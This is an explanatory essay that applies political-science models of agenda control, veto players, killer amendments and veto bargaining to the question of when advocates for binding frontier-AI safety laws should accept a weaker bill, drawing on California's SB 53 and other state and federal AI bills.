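# Coalition strategy for binding AI safety rules: when to accept a weaker rule and how majorities form

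## The choice between a weaker rule and none

Coalition strategy is the choice of whom to join with, and on what terms, when nobody has enough votes to decide alone. This problem recurs in AI safety because people who want strict legal controls on the most capable AI systems seldom have a majority for them, while milder controls may well pass. Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study legislatures and courts with several judges.

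Suppose an advocacy group wants a law requiring government approval before any company releases a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. A friendly legislator instead offers a bill that would make the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to a state agency, but would give no one the power to stop a release. With the group's endorsement, the legislator has just enough votes to pass this bill, but far too few to pass an approval requirement. The group can endorse the bill, keep quiet, or fight it and hope for a better one.

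In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred the release of unreasonably risky models. A year later, the state adopted SB 53, a law on publication and reporting that the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a "weaker sequel".

Writers disagree about whether a weaker rule is better than none. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, observes that a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The report argues that a disclosure law eases this dilemma because it produces evidence on which a later law can rest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated in Congress. Hashim argues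 that passing a weak bill while the political opening is wide could close that opening and forestall something stronger.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), gives a reason why both sides might be right, since the same text may be worth accepting as state law but not as federal law. It calls SB 53 a good first step for a state but a woefully inadequate framework for the country. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can revise a law that has aged badly. Congress can take years to amend one, even when there is general agreement that it needs changing.

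### Binding rules, and where they stand

A binding rule is one that a public authority can enforce. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is not binding in this sense. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but a signatory that broke its promise by dismissing its auditor would not break any law. Senator Adam Schiff objects that such pledges face a collective action problem, because a company that spends time on safety while its rivals do not will fall behind them (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). An enforceable rule eases that pressure for every company it covers.

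The boundary between voluntary and binding rules is less clear than the definition suggests. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework but faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with it (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the company has published it. The federal government has also held back releases without any statute on frontier models. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model in response to what was formally a government request and, according to the Center for American Progress, launched it broadly only after the administration approved in July 2026.

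As of early December 2026, three American states have binding rules for frontier models. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first requirement for yearly outside audits. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describe the three laws together as a de facto national standard because the big developers offer their models everywhere. The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws because its computing-power threshold is ten times lower. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress, none of them law, that would all let the government block dangerous models.

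### A scale of strictness

To reason about the group's choice, put every possible rule on a line from 0 to 10. At 0 there is no legal constraint on AI developers at all. At 10 there is something like the permanent ban on "superintelligence" that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would propose, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Three positions matter most:

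- The **status quo** is at 1. These are the rules that stay in force if no agreement is reached. Here that means a place with no AI statute, where ordinary law on fraud and negligence still applies.
- The advocates' **ideal point** is at 9. An ideal point is the rule an actor would choose if it could decide alone, and for these advocates it is government approval before release.
- The **pivotal member's** ideal point is at 4. The pivotal member is the one whose consent turns a losing proposal into a winning one under the voting rule in force.

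The disclosure bill on offer can go at 3. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

An actor's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point, |outcome − ideal point|. The advocates lose 8 under the status quo, 6 under the disclosure bill and 0 under approval. The pivotal member loses 3 under the status quo, 1 under the disclosure bill and 5 under approval. Both prefer the disclosure bill to no bill. But the pivotal member prefers no bill to approval, so approval fails however hard the advocates push for it.

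Measuring loss by distance makes the strong assumption that the step from 1 to 3 is worth exactly as much to the advocates as the step from 7 to 9. Someone who believes that only the power to stop a release can prevent a catastrophe would reject that assumption. For that person, a law at 3 fails almost as completely as no law, and the only reason to accept it is what it might lead to later. Much of the disagreement between safety advocates who compromise and those who refuse comes from different beliefs about how AI risk works, more than from different views about politics.

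The pivotal member also changes with the voting rule and with elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The pivotal member on an AI bill in January may therefore be someone new, even if no sitting member has changed their mind.

### Sincere and strategic votes

A sincere vote is for the option the voter thinks best, however others vote. A strategic vote is one the voter chooses for its effect on the final outcome, even if it is not for their favourite.

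A hypothetical chamber has 101 members: 50 advocates at 9, 50 opponents of any new rule at 1, and the pivotal member at 4. The chamber is considering the disclosure bill, at 3. A member proposes an amendment that would replace disclosure with government approval, at 9. The chamber votes first on the amendment and then on the bill, amended or not.

If everyone votes sincerely, the amendment fails, since the opponents and the pivotal member both prefer 3 to 9. The bill then passes at 3 with the votes of the advocates and the pivotal member. The opponents can defeat the bill by voting for the amendment, even though it contains the advocates' favourite rule. If the advocates still vote sincerely, the amendment passes by 100 to 1. The amended bill then fails by 51 to 50, because the pivotal member prefers the status quo to approval.

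The advocates can prevent this only by voting against the amendment, even though approval is what they want most. If they do, the amendment fails by 51 to 50 and the bill passes at 3. An advocacy group has no vote in the chamber, but it faces the same problem when deciding whether to demand that its allies support the amendment. Supporters who see only the roll call may mistake the strategic vote for a betrayal.

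### What a single number leaves out

A rule can be weak in its scope, duties, enforcement, penalties or start date. The scale combines these into one number, which simplifies the arithmetic but sometimes misrepresents actual bills.

The three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and in California and Illinois the heaviest duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models pass a fixed threshold, the law's scope widens without an amendment.

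A duty that looks demanding can require little in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that SB 53 would let a company publish a framework stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. An audit does not fully solve this problem. The Illinois auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a modest plan can pass by carrying it out.

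Enforcement depends on staff and money as much as on legal text. The Institute for Security and Technology observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a proposed requirement for federal assessment before release would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The requirement would have little force if the agency could not keep pace with every frontier release.

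SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to its full duties and far less for the largest. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, set the cap at $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. For a violation that lasts a month, a daily cap raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to about $30 million.

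Negotiators can trade these features against each other. Illinois's law adds the audits, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident where California gives them 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. But its audit and framework duties do not begin until January 2028, two years after California's law took effect. An advocate who expects the worst dangers within two years could reasonably consider California's law stricter, while one who is thinking about the 2030s would choose Illinois's.

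The bill that Anthropic circulated is a harder case because it contains a power near the top of the scale, but the strength of that power depends on what triggers it. The government could block a model, but only through a federal judge, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override certain state laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

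With that warning, the main kinds of obligation run roughly from weak to strong as follows.

| Obligation | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes its safety plans and test results | California, New York and Illinois laws |
| Incident reporting | The developer tells an agency about serious failures by a deadline | California, within 15 days |
| Outside audit | An independent party checks what the developer does | Illinois, yearly from 2028 |
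| Liability | The developer pays for harm its models do to others | SAFE AI Act (federal draft) |
| Power to block release | A public authority can keep a model off the market | MONITOR Act (federal bill) |
| Limits on the pace of development | A public authority caps how fast capabilities may grow, even before release | SAFE AI Act (federal draft) |

The place of liability in this order is debatable. The Institute for Security and Technology treats it as what would give the other obligations consequences, so it is more a support for them than a separate step. There is more agreement about which measures have votes. Representative Sam Liccardo, quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as measures that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support. These measures are the top half of the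 table, which is why a pivotal member at 4 is a fair guess.

### The actors, moderate and principled

Legislators write and vote on bills. Governors and presidents sign or veto them, and sometimes act without legislation. Regulators receive the reports and decide how closely to examine them.

Companies lobby on all of this, but they don't all take the same position. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing of the Illinois law and OpenAI endorsed it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law's audits would force private actors into "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Company staff also take positions of their own. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support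 an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Advocacy groups have no formal power in the process, but they draft and endorse bills, and three of them co-sponsored SB 53.

The words "moderate" and "principled" also describe how an actor bargains, though people often use them as praise or abuse. An actor is moderate if its ideal point lies near the middle of the group that must agree. This depends on the group, so a person at 4 on the scale is a moderate in the chamber of 101 but would be an outlier on the board of the advocacy group. An actor is principled if endorsing a rule that falls short of its principle is itself a loss to it, separate from the rule's effects. An actor can be one, both or neither.

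Moderates can have principled reasons for favoring a rule low on the scale, rather than choosing it as a compromise. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), for example, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Suppose the pivotal member holds such a conviction, and endorsing any licensing scheme adds 2 to their loss. A licensing law at 6 would be acceptable on its effects alone, with a loss of 2 against 3 for the status quo. But endorsing it raises the total loss to 4, so the pivotal member refuses.

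Principled actors can also bargain. Suppose the advocates at 9 incur a penalty of 3 for endorsing anything short of government approval, and no bill passes without their endorsement. The disclosure bill at 3 then gives them a total loss of 6 + 3 = 9, against 8 under the status quo, so they reject it. They accept a bill at 5, where their loss is 4 + 3 = 7. Advocates with the same ideal point but no such penalty would have accepted any bill above the status quo at 1.

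## Who can propose and who can block

The result of a vote depends on what the members want, who can make proposals and who can block them. Whoever proposed the disclosure bill chose to set it at 3. If the advocates had written the bill instead, the same 101 members with the same opinions could have passed a law at 7.

### When anyone can propose

Black (1948) described a committee in which nobody controls the agenda. Black assumed that any motion could face any other in a majority vote, and did not ask where the motions come from. The committee has an odd number of members, and the motions lie along a line. Each member has one favorite point on the line and likes a motion less the farther it lies from that point in either direction, a pattern known as single-peaked preferences.

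Under these assumptions, the median member's favorite motion beats every other. In a chamber of 101, the median member is the 51st when members are ranked from the weakest preferred rule to the strictest. If someone proposes a stricter rule than the median member wants, that member and the 50 below them all prefer the median's favorite, and they form a majority. A weaker rule loses for the same reason, since the median member and the 50 above them vote against it. Only one motion can beat every other, as Vlek points out in *Duncan Black*, because two motions cannot each beat the other.

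The hypothetical chamber would therefore end up at 4, whatever the status quo was. If the advocates propose 7 or an opponent proposes 3, someone moves to amend the proposal to 4.

AI bills come closest to this model when members disagree about a number they can easily adjust. For example, in a committee that allows amendments, any member can propose any deadline for incident reports between Illinois's 72 hours and California's 15 days.

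### When one side controls the proposal

In many real decisions, however, only one group can make proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers local school budgets. Officials propose a level of spending, and residents either approve it or get a level that the law fixes in advance. A voter in the middle cannot hold out for a better offer, because nobody else may make one.

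The model covers a single vote with no trading across issues. The agenda setter, who decides which proposal goes to a vote, knows what every voter wants and prefers the largest budget that can pass. Romer and Rosenthal show that little changes if the setter is instead the group with the highest ideal point, and this version fits the advocates at 9.

The pivotal member at 4 loses 3 under the status quo at 1 and would also lose 3 under a bill at 7, so they accept anything up to 7. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so the advocates propose 7 and it passes. A cautious setter would ask for slightly less. In general, if the pivotal member's ideal point is *p* and the status quo *q* lies below it, the strictest bill that can pass is 2*p* − *q*.

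If a disclosure law is already in force and the status quo is 3, the pivotal member is only 1 point from their preferred position and will accept nothing above 5. The advocates still control the agenda, but the strongest rule they can pass is two points weaker than before. If the status quo were 4, the advocates could not pass any stronger rule.

The closer the status quo is to what the pivotal member wants, the less strict a new rule must be to win their support. Opponents of strict rules can exploit this by making small concessions outside the legislature. If the pivotal member came to value the White House accord, though unenforceable, as much as a rule at 2, the strictest rule the advocates could get would fall from 7 to 6. Persuading the pivotal member to want a stricter rule has a larger effect in the other direction. If their ideal point moved from 4 to 5 with the status quo still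 at 1, they would accept anything up to 9, which is all the advocates want.

Next, suppose the agenda setter opposes strict rules, has an ideal point of 3, and proposes 3. The pivotal member would rather have 4 but cannot amend the bill, and 3 is much better for them than 1. The advocates also prefer 3 to 1, and they can only accept or reject the proposal.

| Who makes the proposal | Status quo | Outcome |
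|---|---|---|
| Advocates (ideal point 9), no amendments | 1 | 7 |
| Advocates (ideal point 9), no amendments | 3 | 5 |
| Opponent of strict rules (ideal point 3), no amendments | 1 | 3 |
| Anyone, with free amendments | 1 or 3 | 4 |

The members hold the same opinions in the row that ends at 7 and the row that ends at 3. An advocacy group that spends months debating whether to endorse a bill at 3 might have done better to use that time getting an ally to write the bill.

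A sunset clause ends a rule or program on a set date unless someone renews it. In 1976 Congress was considering a bill to make federal programs start again from zero every five years, in the hope of cutting waste. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this could increase spending. If an agency controls the proposal, it can threaten a majority with no program at all, and the majority will approve a large budget to avoid that. An AI disclosure law at 3 with a sunset clause would work the same way. When it expired, the chamber would be back at 1, and advocates who controlled the renewal bill could ask for 7 instead of 5. But if an opponent who preferred no law controlled the renewal bill, the law would lapse.

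The pivotal member is not always the one in the middle. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, three voters decide how much to spend on replacing a bridge. Which voter is decisive depends on the condition of the old bridge, because some voters lose interest faster than others as the price rises. Measuring every member's loss only by distance from their ideal point misses this effect. A member whose ideal point is 5 but who greatly fears going too far might reject a bill at 7 that a member whose ideal point is 4 would tolerate.

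Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that in presidential systems, despite their name, the legislature usually holds the power to propose. A president can campaign for a bill, but Congress writes it and the president can only sign or veto it. When the Clinton administration sent its health care plan to Congress, committees proposed so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed. In parliamentary systems, the government normally controls the proposal.

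### When a simple majority is not enough

The United States Congress often needs more than a simple majority to change a law. Senators can filibuster a bill, delaying it to keep it from reaching a final vote, and ending a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the decisive vote is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto.

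In Krehbiel's model, all policies lie on a line and the median legislator makes the proposal. Opponents can then filibuster, the president can veto, and a two-thirds majority can override the veto. *Pivotal Politics: A Refinement of Nonmarket Analysis*, a 1999 article on the model, treats Congress as a single chamber, which is defensible as long as the House and Senate have similar preferences.

If the 100 senators in the example are ordered from least strict to strictest, any 60 votes for a stricter law must include the 41st senator or someone less strict. Suppose the middle of the Senate is still at 4 but the 41st senator is at 3. With the status quo at 1, that senator accepts nothing above 5, so advocates who control the agenda get 5 instead of 7. If the president opposes any new rule, a law needs 67 votes and the 34th senator becomes pivotal. If that senator is at 2, nothing above 3 can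 become law.

These numbers are the most that advocates could get if they set the agenda. Krehbiel's own median proposer would ask for and get 4 under a friendly president, but would have to settle for 3 under a hostile one.

Weakening a law takes 60 votes too. Suppose the 60th senator is at 5. Any status quo between 3 and 5, the gridlock interval, is then stuck, because the 41st senator blocks every move up and the 60th blocks every move down. A majority might prefer 4 to the existing law and still be unable to get it. A president who opposes new rules would extend the interval down to 2. The MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) slides on the model conclude that a moderate status quo is hard to change, but that policy often swings dramatically when it does change. The disclosure bill would be stuck once it became law at 3.

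Sponsors can weaken a bill to win the pivotal vote and still fail to pass it. According to the 1999 article, the family leave bill debated in the early 1990s offered unpaid leave, covered only people who had worked at least 25 hours a week for a year, and exempted the highest-paid tenth of a company's workers. The MIT slides still classify the episode as gridlock because the president would veto the bill. *Revolving Gridlock* recounts that a few years earlier, conservative senators filibustered a minimum wage increase until the Democratic leadership dropped it.

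A Senate majority can sometimes choose which pivot it faces. Budget reconciliation lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority, and the Bedrosian Center describes a symposium paper on this possibility by Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution. Funding for an AI agency might pass this way. A licensing requirement is very unlikely to qualify as a budget matter, so it would need 60 votes, four more than the 56 seats Democrats will hold when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

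*Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel, 1996) predicts that supermajority rules will cause gridlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. This fits the political scientist David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many significant laws under unified government as under divided government. Tsebelis gives the same explanation, that American government is in a sense always divided because the minority party nearly always has enough senators to sustain a filibuster.

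Tsebelis's own theory extends beyond Congress. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each one becomes more united internally. A divided chamber that votes by simple majority is easier to move because it contains many possible majorities, and a sponsor needs only one. Under a supermajority rule, unity instead makes change easier, because the last vote a sponsor needs is closer to the middle in a united chamber than in a divided one.

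Adding a veto player doesn't always change which bills can pass. Suppose an AI bill needs the consent of a president at 2 and a House at 6, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules and the status quo is 1. The president accepts up to 3, and the House would go much further. Adding a Senate at 4 creates no obstacle, because it would accept any bill that the other two accept. Tsebelis says that the other two "absorb" it. Sponsors can use this to identify wasted concessions. Softening the bill from 7 to 5 to please the Senate achieves nothing, because the president would still reject it.

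Members who will never vote yes also raise the share of the remaining votes that a bill needs to pass. Governments in France's Fourth Republic sometimes announced that they would not count Communist votes in their favor, which in effect forced them to win a supermajority of the other parties' votes. Similarly, if 10 of the 50 advocates in the chamber of 101 refuse to vote for anything short of government approval, the sponsor of a weaker AI bill needs 51 of the remaining 91 votes, or 56 percent.

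### Amendments and the order of votes

A middle option can keep a chamber from having to choose between extremes. If the only alternatives are government approval at 9 and the status quo at 1, the status quo wins by 51 to 50. If the disclosure bill at 3 is also on the agenda, it beats both.

An extra option can also cause a bill to fail. An amendment that does this by winning a majority is called a killer amendment. In the chamber of 101, the government approval amendment becomes a killer amendment if the advocates vote for it.

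This trick should seldom work on experienced legislators. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2024), in *Voting on the flag of the Weimar Republic*, summarize the standard result. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, and the members know each other's preferences and vote strategically, that option wins whatever the order of the votes. *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (Wilkerson, 1999) found that such amendments rarely, if ever, caused a bill to fail. Advocates of AI rules still face some risk, because the defense depends on strategic votes, which Gershkov and colleagues note legislators often struggle to explain to constituents.

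Scholars disagree about how much power the order of votes confers. Experiments in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) suggested that in some circumstances a person could control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. Later theorists argued that strategic voting takes away most of that power. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, replied that these theorists had assumed a more orderly type of agenda than Congress often uses. The order of votes has more influence under the full range of agendas that parliamentary practice allows, even when everyone votes strategically.

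Germany's constitutional assembly faced several of these problems at once in 1919, when it had to choose a national flag. The Social Democrats, the largest party in government, wanted black, red and gold, colors associated with progressive and antimonarchist ideas. Conservatives wanted to keep the black, white and red of the old empire. A small far-left party wanted plain red. Members of two centrist parties then proposed a compromise. The national colors would be black, red and gold, but the fleet would have a separate flag in the imperial colors, with a small black, red and gold flag in its corner.

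The assembly voted on the proposals one at a time, starting with the most extreme, and stopped as soon as one won a majority. Red lost, and then the imperial colors lost by 190 to 111. The compromise passed by 211 to 90, so the government's proposal never came to a vote.

All 107 Social Democrats present voted for the compromise. If they had voted against it, it would have failed, and the assembly would have adopted the flag their own government had proposed. Gershkov and colleagues think the Social Democrats most likely changed their minds after seeing more than 100 votes for the imperial colors. In their model, members care about each other's opinions, so an early vote gives them new information about what they should support. The roll calls can't prove this, because a party that had wanted the compromise all along would have voted the same way.

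Once the imperial colors had lost, the compromise was the closest remaining option to what the conservatives wanted, yet 49 of the 50 members present from the two right-wing parties voted against it. So did 20 members of the governing coalition. If all 69 had supported the compromise, it could have passed without any Social Democratic votes, by 167 to 125 among the members who voted yes or no both times. Gershkov and colleagues speculate that the conservatives voted this way to make their threat to reject the entire constitution more credible. The conservatives may also have expected the Social Democrats to save the compromise, in which case they lost nothing by opposing it.

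A faction in AI politics may also denounce a weak bill as worthless while counting on others to pass it. If two factions do this at the same time, the bill fails.

The German case also helps show when to demand a vote on a strong rule. In the model of Gershkov and colleagues, it is best to vote on the less popular extreme first, because that reveals how many people support it before anyone has to settle for a compromise. If supporters of government approval can win 40 percent in an early recorded vote, some members in the middle may accept a stricter compromise than they had planned to. Winning only 10 percent would have the opposite effect.

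### When members divide benefits

An AI safety law applies to everyone, whether or not they voted for it, whereas a legislature can give public money to some districts and not others. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models how a legislature with an odd number of members, *n*, divides a fixed sum. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the members vote on it immediately. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, and this repeats until a majority accepts a proposal.

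A member who rejects an offer can expect, by symmetry, an average share of 1/*n* if bargaining continues, but delay reduces its present value to δ/*n*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Members therefore accept any offer of at least δ/*n*. The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 partners, gives each of them δ/*n* and everyone else nothing, and keeps 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*). In a chamber of 101 members where delay does not reduce the value of a share (δ = 1), the proposer keeps just over half of the money, fifty partners get about 1 percent each, and the other fifty members get nothing.

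No member here is pivotal because of their convictions, and the proposer can choose any fifty partners. If some members would vote yes for smaller concessions than others, the proposer would choose them.

Kagel and Lehrer (2000) summarize the prediction that allowing amendments slows agreement and makes the split more even, because a proposer who is too greedy risks an amendment. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found both effects in the laboratory. Proposers took more than their partners with or without amendments, and when amendments were barred, players gradually learned to give shares only to as many partners as they needed. The theory was less accurate about the details, particularly how often these smallest possible majorities formed. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach later reworked the case with amendments and predict longer delays and less equal shares than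 Baron and Ferejohn did.

AI bills contain some benefits of this kind, such as research grants, computing resources for universities and the location of a new agency's offices. Exemptions can work similarly. The revenue threshold in the California and Illinois laws gives smaller developers less reason to lobby against them. A sponsor who finds the pivotal member at 4 too hard to move might offer a laboratory to another member with no strong view about AI. Such an offer is unlikely to work on someone who thinks licensing software is wrong. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) combine the two kinds of politics in a model where party leaders spend resources on building or blocking majorities, and the minority party has a right to offer an amendment.

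### When one line is not enough

The most serious criticism of models that place policies on a single line is that bills usually raise more than one question. Tsebelis wrote in 1995 that a two-chamber legislature is quite unlikely to be deciding on a single dimension. With two or more dimensions, Black's result generally fails, and there may be no option that beats all the others.

A hypothetical chamber has three equal blocs and chooses among three options: a disclosure law that leaves state laws alone, an audit law that overrides them, and no federal law.

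- The safety bloc prefers audits, then disclosure, then no law.
- The states' rights bloc prefers disclosure, then no law, then audits.
- The business bloc prefers no law, but if there has to be one, it would rather have audits under a single national rule than disclosure on top of the state laws.

Disclosure beats having no law, with the votes of the safety and states' rights blocs. Having no law beats audits, and audits beat disclosure, so each option loses to one of the others. If everyone votes sincerely, a leader can get their way by choosing the order of the votes, without changing anyone's mind. A leader who wants no law can hold the vote between disclosure and audits first, then put the winner, audits, against no law. A leader who wants disclosure can start with audits against no law, then put the winner, no law, against disclosure.

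Defenders of simple models have several replies. Krehbiel argues, in the chapter that Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2008) reprint as *Pivotal Politics*, that even a simple answer to a difficult question is better than none. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show mathematically that under certain conditions no proposal can defeat the average voter's favorite, however many dimensions there are, if a change requires a 64 percent majority. The Senate's 60 percent threshold is just below this and the two-thirds needed to override a veto is above it, so supermajority rules may reduce the chaos even as they cause gridlock. Tsebelis built veto player theory for several dimensions from the start, and the rule about absorbed players holds in any number of them.

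Legislatures can also restore order by restricting amendments. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999) models a chamber that sees a committee's bill and then decides by majority whether to allow amendments. When the policy has more than one dimension, the majority almost always chooses to bar them. Take-it-or-leave-it offers of the kind Romer and Rosenthal describe may therefore be more common than we would expect for such a harsh procedure.

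Legislators' positions on a state AI bill about disclosure and audits fit reasonably well on one line from weaker to stricter rules, because most of the argument is about how much to demand of developers. One line isn't enough for a federal bill that also overrides state laws, since a member could want strict rules and still refuse to let Congress displace California's.

Evidence from actual votes has not settled which model is best. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Woon (2005) observed that researchers tended to test one theory at a time and report success, even though the theories differed considerably. Their own comparison of several theories on the same final-passage votes was inconclusive. An advocate can therefore trust the direction of these effects more than their size. A strong existing law probably makes the next one harder to pass, but an advocate can't count on the loss being exactly two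 points.

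## Bargaining with a governor who can veto

The models above assume that whoever makes a proposal knows what the other side will accept. If legislatures always knew this about governors, vetoes would never happen, because no sponsor would pursue a bill that the governor was sure to reject. Cameron and McCarty (2004) point out in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that an executive could then have great power without ever using the veto, since legislators would weaken their bills to get a signature.

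Repeated attempts would not change the outcome either. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that, if both sides know each other's preferences, the legislature makes the same offer no matter how many rounds the bargaining can last. In that case, the governor gains nothing from an early veto because the legislature already knows the governor's preferences.

Yet governors do veto bills. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill, on September 29, 2024, and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. Political scientists have two main explanations for vetoes. Either the legislature misjudged what the executive would accept, or someone was trying to impress an audience.

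### When the legislature has to guess

Charles Cameron's model of veto bargaining starts from the first explanation. In a simplified version on the 0-to-10 scale of strictness, the status quo is at 1, and the legislature is a single actor that has an ideal point of 6 and cannot override a veto. The governor is either flexible, with an ideal point of 4, or tough, with an ideal point of 2, and the legislature does not know which.

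A flexible governor would accept any bill up to 7, including the legislature's favorite at 6, while a tough governor would accept nothing above 3. The legislature can pass a bill at 3, which either governor would sign, and take a certain loss of 3. Or it can pass the bill at 6 and lose nothing if the governor is flexible, but lose 5 if the governor is tough and vetoes it.

Let π be the probability that the governor is tough. The expected loss from passing 6 is 5π, which is less than 3 whenever π is below 0.6. A legislature that thinks the two types are equally likely will therefore pass the stricter bill, and the governor will veto it half the time.

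Legislatures that want more take bigger risks. A legislature with an ideal point of 5 would gamble only if π were below one-half, while one at 9, which would ask a flexible governor for 7, would gamble with π up to two-thirds.

Suppose the legislature can try again after a veto unless bargaining breaks down, which happens with probability ρ. If only a tough governor would veto 6, the legislature will infer from a veto that the governor is tough, and its next bill will be at 3. But a flexible governor can anticipate this. Signing 6 gives that governor a loss of 2. Vetoing it gives a loss of 1 if the bill at 3 follows and 3 if bargaining breaks down, for an average of 1 + 2ρ. The flexible governor therefore signs only if ρ is at least one-half.

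If a second bill is more likely than that, a flexible governor does better to veto a bill they prefer to the status quo, in the hope that the legislature will mistake them for a tough one. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. It makes vetoes harder to interpret, because the legislature can no longer be sure that the governor who rejected 6 would also have rejected 5.

The second chance also makes the legislature bolder. When ρ is one-half, it is willing to open with 6 as long as π is below 0.75, compared with 0.6 when there is no second chance.

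Cameron's full model allows a range of possible executives instead of two. Each new version of a vetoed bill concedes more and has some chance of being signed, and some executives veto strategically in the first round. Bargaining is harder over important bills because powerful sponsors are likely to bring them back. The model predicts that executives will veto these bills more often, and that sponsors will bring them back more often but with smaller concessions.

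An executive's reputation can also carry over from one bill to another. In a model by McCarty, an executive early in a term may veto one bill to get better offers on the next, and a legislature that expects this will start with milder bills. The effect is weaker when the two sides want similar things, as they often do when one party controls both branches.

Threatening a veto is an easier way to influence the next bill than vetoing one, but it conveys less because it is easy. A governor who would happily sign the legislature's favorite bill may say so, but all other governors have reason to sound equally tough. The legislature therefore learns from a threat that it should concede something, but not how much.

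In theory, a veto can lead to a stricter bill. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, 2023) shows that under some conditions a patient legislature can do as well as if it could commit to its future offers. The legislature starts with a bill that only executives who prefer something close to the status quo will accept. A veto then reveals that the executive wants more change, so the next bill can be stricter. A sponsor whose bill was vetoed should therefore ask whether the governor wanted a stricter bill or a weaker one.

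### What happened after presidential vetoes

The main evidence comes from presidential vetoes. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* summarizes 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20 percent for very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents controlled Congress. A veto generally killed a minor bill, but Congress often revised and repassed the most consequential ones.

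Cameron could not directly measure how far a revised bill had moved, so he used roll-call votes. On each vote, one point on the left-right line best separates the legislators who voted yes from those who voted no. Because both versions of the bill compete with the same status quo, if that point moves toward the president between the first version and the second, the content has presumably moved that way too. Cameron finds that such shifts were common and apparently substantial. *Testing the Models*, a chapter of his book *Veto Bargaining*, uses the same method to estimate both the direction and size of the concessions.

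According to student notes on the book, archived as Wikisum's *Cameron*, 80 percent of repassed bills included some concession, but the notes come with a warning not to rely on them. Even if the figure is right, it covers only bills that Congress passed again, so a sponsor cannot use it to estimate how likely Congress is to repass a vetoed bill.

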